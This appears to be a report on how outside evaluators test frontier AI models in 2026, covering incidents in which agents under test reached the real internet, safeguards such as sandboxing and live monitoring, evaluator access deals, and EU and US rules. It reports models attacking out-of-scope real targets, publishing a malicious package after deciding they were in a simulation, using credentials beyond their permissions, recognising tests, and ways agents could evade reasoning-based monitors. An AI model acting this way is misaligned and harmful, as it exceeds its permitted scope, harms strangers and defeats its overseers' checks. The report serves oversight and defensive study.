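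| How it came to light | An alert about Tor traffic | Irregular told OpenAI | Anthropic reviewed past runs | Not stated in early August |
| What changed | Tighter network controls, live monitoring, checks on test design | OpenAI promised to review outside testing; Irregular added safeguards | Anthropic paused outside cyber tests, then set conditions for them | Meta opened an investigation |

### Scope, isolation, instruction and monitoring

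UK AISI's main failure was giving its agents a connection to the whole internet when it meant them to attack only the simulated networks. The prompts in Anthropic's cases also failed to limit the scope, since they didn't restrict where Claude could look for the flag.

Isolation failed at Irregular because the network did not enforce the rule against internet access, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew this. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a test's scope can be correct while its environment is wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped. One simple check is a program on the agent's machine that tries to reach several outside addresses before each run and allows the run to start only if every attempt fails.

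Anthropic's prompts made the open connection more dangerous by telling Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. When the models found a working connection, they could dismiss it as part of the exercise. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic now tells its partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

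In July, Anthropic thought that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated the scope, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. But its later assessment concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task. For that assessment, researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when they made the simulation less plausible, and stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic also said that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

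Clear instructions take little effort to write and evidently help with some models. But an evaluator cannot know beforehand whether a new model will follow them under pressure, since the purpose of the test is often to find out how the model behaves.

Monitoring failed in every case with a published account, because nobody was watching the agents closely enough to stop them as they worked. UK AISI's alert came from general security software, and Anthropic generally reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is unlikely to catch something this rare unless the sample is very large. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a random sample of 300 would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of them. Anthropic would have needed to sample about 39% of the runs, roughly 55,000, for a 95% chance of including at least one.

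Anthropic says the runs in its four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone checking every four hours would have had at least two chances to stop each run.

A monitor's effectiveness also depends on what it reads. Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI's tests of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, point to a related problem. Forkast, a trade outlet, reports that when testers told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor reading only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that also checks network connections has evidence that does not depend on what the model writes.

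### Least privilege for the agent

UK AISI had permission to run the test, and its agents inherited an almost unrestricted internet connection. An employee with internet access at work understands that they may not use it to trick strangers into accepting malicious code. An evaluator can't count on an agent to set such limits for itself, so the agent needs narrower permissions than the person who runs it.

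UK AISI's agents needed the internet only to download tools. The institute could have copied a large collection of tools onto a server inside the range and closed the outside connection. Agents could have requested anything else through a gateway, a computer that all outgoing traffic must pass through. Three US agencies recommended this approach on 16 October. According to The Vanguard USA, their published practices advise operators to limit agents to a strict list of approved addresses and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway.

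A list of approved sites may still be too broad. GitHub hosts many useful tools, but it is also where the agent submitted its malicious code. The gateway would have to allow downloads from GitHub but refuse uploads, and since web traffic is normally encrypted, it would have to decrypt each request to tell them apart. A local copy of the tools avoids this problem, although someone has to choose what goes in it.

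Limiting the credentials an evaluator issues would not have been enough either. UK AISI's agents created their own accounts on outside services, and Sol picked up a token it found in public. No list of UK AISI's permissions would have included these, and the institute could not revoke them by disabling its own accounts. It had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. Limits therefore have to cover the connections an agent can make as well as the credentials it receives.

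The evaluator can also limit how many systems an agent contacts. If a range contains 20 computers, software could halt a run as soon as the agent tries to reach a 21st address. This limit would have almost immediately stopped the research model that scanned about 9,000 targets, even with the internet connection open.

The Irregular cases show the limits of this lesson. Those agents were supposed to have the least privilege, with no internet access. The rule failed because nobody had checked that the network enforced it. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US agencies advise operators to design controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. An evaluator that accepts this assumption needs a second barrier that works when the first is misconfigured, such as a monitor that ends the run if a supposedly sealed machine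 receives any reply from outside.

### What the organisations changed

UK AISI announced three changes in August. First, it is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges and will require a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. Second, it is introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. Third, it will design evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its permitted scope, and will check that the intended solution to each task works. The institute admitted that it had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved. On 1 October, AISI published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which describes the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

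OpenAI said on 4 August that it would review its approach to outside testing in the coming weeks. The review would cover how the company identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, and assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions. Ideally, a developer would settle most of these matters before granting any access.

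Anthropic went further. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and had resumed them by 31 August under new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them:

| Condition | What the evaluator does | What it might have prevented |
|---|---|---|
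| No internet by default | Allows a connection only to the model's API, and verifies this before each evaluation | The attacks from Irregular's environment |
| Keys outside the sandbox | Stores API keys where the agent can't reach them | Theft or misuse of the evaluator's own key |
| An escape test | Asks the model to try to break out, under close supervision and without internet access | Escapes through unknown flaws |
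| Solvable tasks | Confirms that each challenge has a solution within its scope | The search for other targets when the intended one was unreachable |
| Written scope | States the permitted targets and actions as instructions | Some of the attacks on real companies |
| Live monitoring | Watches reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends a run that leaves its scope | Long attacks that nobody noticed |

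Keeping the key outside the sandbox is straightforward. The agent's software sends each request to a relay on another computer, which adds the key and forwards the request to the developer. An agent that searches its own machine finds no key to steal or leave in public.

The escape test carries some risk because it asks a model to attempt the escape that the evaluator wants to prevent. Anthropic therefore recommends running it inside a second sandbox if possible, and telling the model to stop and report if it gets out. The US agencies similarly advise operators to use AI systems for this purpose only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

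These conditions also affect how much access an evaluator needs. An evaluator who must monitor a model's reasoning has to see it, but developers sometimes withhold the raw chain of thought, so a developer that imposes this condition should provide it. If an evaluator wants internet access while testing an unreleased model, Anthropic will work with it to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. This is sensible after the incidents, but it gives the developer more influence over how outsiders test its model.

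Irregular promised an open white paper on running evaluations securely but gave no publication date. Its spokesperson told The Record that the incidents had not involved a sandbox escape or "a sophisticated cyber action". The first claim matches Anthropic's account, but the second is hard to reconcile with the effort Mythos 5 put into publishing its package. According to SC Media, Irregular has since described further work on documenting set-ups, sharing forensic evidence and rechecking its environments.

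The US agencies' practices cover detection and recovery as well as access. The agencies suggest placing decoys, called canaries, in test environments. No agent should touch a canary during an approved task, so any contact is a warning. For instance, a fake password on a machine outside the range would reveal an agent that had reached the machine and tried the password. The agencies also suggest that operators check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident.

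The agencies also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions from anyone, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies or controls. The word "implicit" matters in UK AISI's case because the institute had never told its agents to leave real people alone. An action caused by a prompt injection does not count, because the agent was following somebody's instructions.

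### Testing without live targets

Cutting off internet access makes a test less realistic, because a real attacker can look up documentation, download new tools and rent a server. A local server stocked with documentation and tools makes up for much of this, but nobody can predict every tool a capable model might need.

The loss is smaller if the evaluator wants to know whether a model will go out of scope, because testing this doesn't require a real victim. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for this in September 2026, in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

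At these rates, simulation is an efficient way to screen a model before giving it live access. Nine independent runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such attack by Astra, and about 46 would give the same chance for Sol. UK AISI's July test needed no more runs than that to reveal the behaviour in Mythos 5, but it harmed real people in the process.

The rates are less useful as predictions. The test counted completed attacks, so Astra's higher figure could partly reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness. In its safety overview of Astra, however, OpenAI reports from its own evaluations that the model is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be true, because OpenAI's covers a range of situations and UK AISI's concerns one kind of attack. Together, they show that a model's ranking can depend on the scenario.

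A model may also behave differently because it recognises the simulation. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. If they would have stopped on the real internet, the 30% figure overstates how often they would cause harm there. But Mythos 5 had wrongly said the same thing on the real internet, so an evaluator can't dismiss the result just because a model says it is in a test.

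There is very little live data to check the simulations against. Sol took unapproved actions in one of its 35 runs (about 3%) at UK AISI in July, but that figure covers any out-of-scope action on a different task. Letting agents attack more strangers to collect better data would be irresponsible. An evaluator could instead put its own servers on the internet, running real software, and have staff who know about the test and have agreed to take part play the maintainers and customers. The gateway would let the agent reach only those servers.

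## How much access do evaluators get in practice, and is it enough?

In 2024 most outside evaluators of closed models could only send prompts and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that this was too little. An evaluator who sees only answers learns how the model behaves on the prompts they tried, but little about why. With white-box access, the evaluator can use the model's internal numbers to search for harmful behaviour, or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also called for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, data and the developer's own test results, because some faults are easier to find by examining how a company built a model than by reading the model's answers.

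The debate has since shifted from the model to the company that develops it. A developer's own AI agents may work on its code and servers before any customer can use the model. Tests through an API don't show what permissions those agents have or who reads their logs. Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, argue in a September 2026 paper on embedded assessments that evaluators can examine such risks more deeply from inside the company, and that the developer can also apply stronger security controls there.

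### What wider access has revealed

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which four teams with different levels of access tried to find the hidden aim a model had been trained to pursue. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could use the model only through an API, and failed. Four teams are too few to rule out differences in skill as the explanation. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which helped more.

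Extra information can also change what an evaluator concludes from the same runs. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers examined how the model had succeeded. In Apollo's sandbagging test, GPT-5.5's reasoning often showed that it recognised a test, although its answers gave little sign of this. The extra information made GPT-5.4 look less capable and GPT-5.5 less trustworthy, so more access doesn't always shift the findings in the same direction.

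Evaluators have also found faults by working inside a developer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI, where they could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal monitoring system, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions. An evaluator with only API access would have had little chance of finding these, because the system monitors OpenAI's own agents.

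OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify this. The pilot shows that two people with access to the code could find flaws that OpenAI had not already fixed, but it gives no estimate of how many they missed.

Deep access helps evaluators much less if they lack the time to use it. METR (2026) reports that two of its staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI at first gave them only two days and then invited them back twice. The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. Readers could therefore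 learn how the agents behaved during the attack, but not whether OpenAI had investigated it properly.

### What evaluators usually receive

METR had more typical access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It received API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). Most of this corresponds to AL1, the lowest of the three access levels. METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, so readers can allow for it, but they can't tell whether the approval process changed what METR published.

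METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader exercise that looked at companies instead of single models. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including raw chains of thought, and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers then approved which non-public facts METR could publish. METR learned things about each company that testing a single model could not have shown, but it still relied partly on what the developers chose to tell it.

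Evaluators accept such terms partly because they have little bargaining power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra. It reduced the scope of its test to fit, but then received only four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators.

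*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe the access an evaluator receives. According to the paper, current audits reach AAL-1 at most. An AAL-2 audit relies less on the company's statements, uses more non-public information and considers the whole company. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technology or organisation needed. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all benefit if developers followed its advice. Still, its account of current practice fits the cases above, in which evaluators saw a good deal but had to trust the developer about the rest.

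### The promise of employee-like access

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic pledged to let evaluators work inside the company. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that his company would do the same, and described the access as "employee-like".

Employees don't all see the same things, so this phrase needs a more precise definition. In October METR proposed one, quoted in Mother Jones. Outside experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include the company's simulation tools and the code that trains its models. Under this definition, an evaluator who studies alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) would see what OpenAI's own alignment researchers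 see, but would have no claim to customer contracts or payroll records.

Charnock and colleagues also recommend that evaluators examine at least how a developer monitors its internal agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and how well its models are aligned. They propose continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating serious concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

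OpenAI published its own expectations for outside assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas and seven principles, including one that gives it time to fix findings before publication. The delay makes sense for a vulnerability that attackers could use, but there is less reason to delay a finding about poor safety practice, which would help attackers much less. A fixed deadline would stop a slow repair from delaying publication indefinitely.

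### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety in the next five years. That money is for safety in general, so the amount is a poor guide to how many people will do the embedded work.

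Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies also have a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and NPR reports that Accenture promotes Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, publishing it could hurt their colleagues' sales. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not mention this possible conflict of interest. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

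Non-profits also have ties to developers. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it said in one report that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. It shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that in a field this small, qualified people have probably crossed paths in their careers.

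Experts with no connections would therefore be hard to find. The rule in the open letter is easier to follow, because a developer can check whether a firm sells its products. Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. That would remove the fee, but the evaluators would still need Anthropic's permission to evaluate its models again.

### OpenAI's four agreements

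On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering some of the resources its own researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the detail for each agreement. In outline, the terms are:

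| Evaluator | Question | Models and records | Staff contact | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Approved researchers; others through OpenAI | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misaligned behaviour? | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, monitoring records | None listed | Findings, with redactions |
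| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Approved researchers | Findings, but no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What goes wrong inside a model during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers are its main audience | Findings as the work progresses |

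Apollo has the most detailed agreement. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and check four of the company's claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- no model has attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

Evaluators would need complete records of internal use to support the third claim, because a single log of a model covertly disabling a monitor would refute it. Apollo will publish which questions it could not assess.

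The agreement also has unusual rules about publishing what Apollo learns in interviews. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from server logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but they may also keep a true statement from the public if there is no other evidence for it.

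METR will study a single training run, OpenAI's largest using reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, which can also teach it to cheat. METR can sample checkpoints from the run, read the model's attempts, and decide for itself what to look for within the run. This is much deeper access than it had to GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when it received the finished model through an API. It could, for instance, find the stage of training at which a bad behaviour first appeared. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment, and according to thezvi it had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the company's monitors, but have not settled its scope.

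Transluce will spend about six weeks on the tests OpenAI uses to check alignment late in training. The two organisations intend to continue for about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and with information on how test results affect release decisions. The second stage may matter more, because good tests do little for safety if OpenAI ignores the results.

Goodfire, which studies the internal computations of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and the description supports his view. Outsiders learn less from this kind of help than from an assessment written for them, though a company may well need it.

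### The dispute over scope

Many safety researchers said the agreements fell short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

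An approved list of interviewees can weaken a finding even if the company chooses the names in good faith. Suppose 3 of 100 relevant employees know about a problem. An evaluator who interviews ten at random has about a 27% chance of meeting at least one of the three. A company trying to help could raise that chance by suggesting the people who know most, while a company with something to hide could lower it to zero by leaving out all three. The evaluator can't easily tell which kind of list it received. Access to Slack would provide a partial check, because a search for the monitor's name might turn up a discussion involving people nobody had thought to suggest.

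In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that the evaluators would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

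Her description seems fair for METR's training run and Apollo's checkpoints, but it doesn't answer Von Arx's complaint, which is about what each project's scope leaves out. According to thezvi, none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve individual members of the evaluators' teams. The lack of an industry standard explains why the four agreements differ, but OpenAI didn't need one to give its evaluators the access its chief executive had described.

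The agreements may still be worth having. If Apollo finds a case of subversion in OpenAI's records, that is just as serious whether or not Apollo could read Slack. The narrow scope matters most if the evaluators find nothing, because readers may then wrongly assume the result covers the whole company.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Contact with employees also depends on whether they feel free to talk. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three people who had mishandled sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. They were the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported this first, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Journal's sources said OpenAI had accused the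 three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

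Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking openly.

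OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. The company did not say what the breach was. It also said it remained committed to embedded evaluators and was finalising contracts with them.

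Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without harming the people involved. But the researchers say they never received the details of the accusation, and without them they can't answer it. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR in November, but its scope was narrower than METR wanted.

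Whatever happened in this case, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A developer could reassure them with a written rule. For example, staff could discuss anything within the agreed scope without asking first, and a named security officer would answer questions about everything else within a day. An employee who followed the rule would have a record to point to, and a developer that suspected a leak could show which part of the rule the employee had broken.

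### Telling a security limit from a limit that shields the developer

Some of these restrictions protect secrets that thieves or competitors could use. Others may mainly protect the developer from embarrassment, but the developer can describe both kinds as security measures. An evaluator can ask four questions about any restriction.

According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. Almost everything inside an AI company is intellectual property, so citing it explains very little. An explanation is more useful if the developer names the secret and the harm from revealing it, such as "this file lists our training data, and a competitor could copy the mixture". The evaluator can then suggest a smaller restriction, such as redacting the proportions or reading the file in a secure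 room. If the developer refuses every alternative that would protect the secret, protecting it is probably not the only motive.

**Can the evaluator appeal?** The appeal should go to someone who did not build the system and is not responsible for its release date. It should also be quick, because an appeal that took ten working days would use up a third of Transluce's six-week project. OpenAI lists oversight and dispute resolution among its protocols, but whether these work will depend on who makes the decision and how soon.

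**May the evaluator publish what the developer refused?** In the pilot at OpenAI, the company received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers could not judge how much was missing. Apollo's later terms are better because OpenAI may ask it to remove evidence that is confidential, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. An evaluator can usually say "we asked for the records of one monitor and did not get them" without helping an attacker. If that statement would reveal an unfixed weakness, the evaluator could publish it after the weakness is fixed.

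Evaluators' access should be compared with that of employees who study similar questions, as METR proposed. If OpenAI's own alignment researchers can't download a model's weights, it is reasonable to stop Apollo from downloading them too. But OpenAI needs a further reason to refuse Apollo any access those researchers do have, such as the ability to search Slack. It may have one, since evaluators also work with its competitors, and CNA reports that AI companies worry about embedded staff taking secrets to rivals.

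A restriction can fail the employee test and still be justified. METR's and Redwood's researchers had escorts during the pilot and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Employees probably work under looser rules, but these precautions make theft harder without hiding evidence from the evaluator.

Closing Slack to evaluators is harder to defend, because it removes evidence and OpenAI's reply to NPR did not explain the decision. Slack messages may well include private conversations, legal advice and plans for products unrelated to an assessment. OpenAI could protect these by giving evaluators read-only access, on a company device, to the channels where staff discuss the systems under review. It could exclude legal and personnel channels, log every search, and let the evaluators publish a list of any other channels it refused to open.

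## What do laws, standards and contracts require?

OpenAI could keep its embedded evaluators out of Slack because it had invited them in and could set the terms. A law can reduce that freedom by obliging developers to grant access, and other rules can oblige whoever receives the access to protect it. Several measures in Europe and the United States combine the two duties, but their legal force varies:

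| Measure | Legal force | Duty to grant access | Duty to secure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Binding | Developers must open a model to the European Commission when it asks | The Commission's outside experts must protect what they see |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the Act | Developers that sign must give evaluators adequate access, information and time | Developers and evaluators both need security measures |
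| FRONTIER Act (US) | Proposed | Developers would have to open records, systems and staff to auditors | Developers could impose security rules on auditors |
| Evaluation contract | Binding on the two sides that sign it | Whatever the developer agrees to | The evaluator must protect confidential information |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, sets out one way to meet them. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act, so a company that doesn't sign must prove its compliance another way.

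A developer that signs the Code must have independent outsiders, as well as its own staff, evaluate its model before release. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that counts as a safe reference, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer offering poor terms might find no willing evaluator, and would then have to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

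Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include a helpful-only model, its chain of thought, the probabilities of its output words and its activations. They should also get relevant information, such as the model's standing instructions and past test results. The Code adds computing power and engineering support to help find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. It gives 20 business days for most evaluations as an example, not a fixed minimum, but SecureBio had only four days with GPT-6 Astra.

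The meaning of "adequate" is open to dispute. Charnock and colleagues believe that their levels AL1, AL2 and AL3 match the Code's standards of best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods, respectively. They suggest AL1 for a minor update and AL2 for a model with a significant jump in ability. This is their own reading, and a developer could still call a new model a minor update when the evaluator sees a significant jump.

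The Code requires developers to use multi-factor authentication, restrict account sharing, and isolate models in sandboxes. They must also limit how many people can access unreleased model weights and run background checks on employees and contractors who might have access. The Code's provisions for evaluator access do not override the background check requirement, so a check that takes three weeks should start well before the evaluation. Evaluators need their own security protocols and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

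These measures are only partly suited to evaluators. The Code describes a typical outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company, but a thief with an evaluator's token would already have some access. The Code also asks developers to check at least every six months who is authorised to access a model's weights. If an engineer forgot to remove a tester's permission just after one of these checks, it could stay open for almost six months after the ten-day test. The security appendix doesn't require temporary accounts to expire automatically, so a developer would still need a control like NIST's AC-2(2).

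### Who may keep the log

Before a model's release, the Code also bars a developer from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluation without the evaluator's express permission. Recording logins and counting queries would probably still be allowed. Running a classifier that scores prompts would not be allowed without that permission, even in record-only mode, because the classifier has to analyse each input.

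After release, a looser rule allows the developer to store and analyse evaluators' results, but only to assess and reduce serious risks from the model. The developer may not train on the inputs or outputs without permission.

A developer has good reason to want some record of how evaluators use a helpful-only model, so the evaluator could agree in the contract to limited logging. For example, the contract could allow the developer to keep the time, account, classifier score and fingerprint of each query, and to store the text in a sealed log.

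### The Commission's own evaluations

Article 92 of the AI Act goes further than the Code because the Commission does not need the developer's consent to evaluate a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* gives 2 August 2026 as the date this power took effect. Each request for access must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusing, as the text in Bluenote Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations* shows.

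*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, explains how developers must provide access. The European Commission can ask for an API, source code, weights, the computers that host the model, or the ability to inspect and change the system as it runs. It can also ask for all the access the developer's employees have, and more. METR and Apollo Research had to negotiate for some of the access that the Commission can demand.

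The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and a time limit, which is the deadline for opening the access. The regulation does not require a date for closing it. The Commission could include an end date among the conditions, and would be wise to do so, because an attacker could use an expert's forgotten account.

The regulation also lets the Commission order a developer to switch off any logging that could track its access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps the developer from learning the test questions. But if somebody stole an expert's credential while the logs were off, the developer might have no record of what the thief did. The Commission should therefore keep its own complete log, and order the developer to switch off only the logging that would reveal the test. The developer could still record login times, for example, because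 they would reveal very little about the questions.

Experts must maintain security protocols throughout their appointment, and the Commission can dismiss one who fails to protect confidential information. A developer can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce would all have to declare their agreements with OpenAI. The regulation does not automatically exclude them for having these agreements, which matters because the field is so small.

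### Measures in the United States

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the American proposal with the most detail on access. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and went to two House committees. It would require two kinds of outside review, depending on the size of the company:

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
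|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Question | Does the developer follow its own published safety framework? | Is the framework good enough? |
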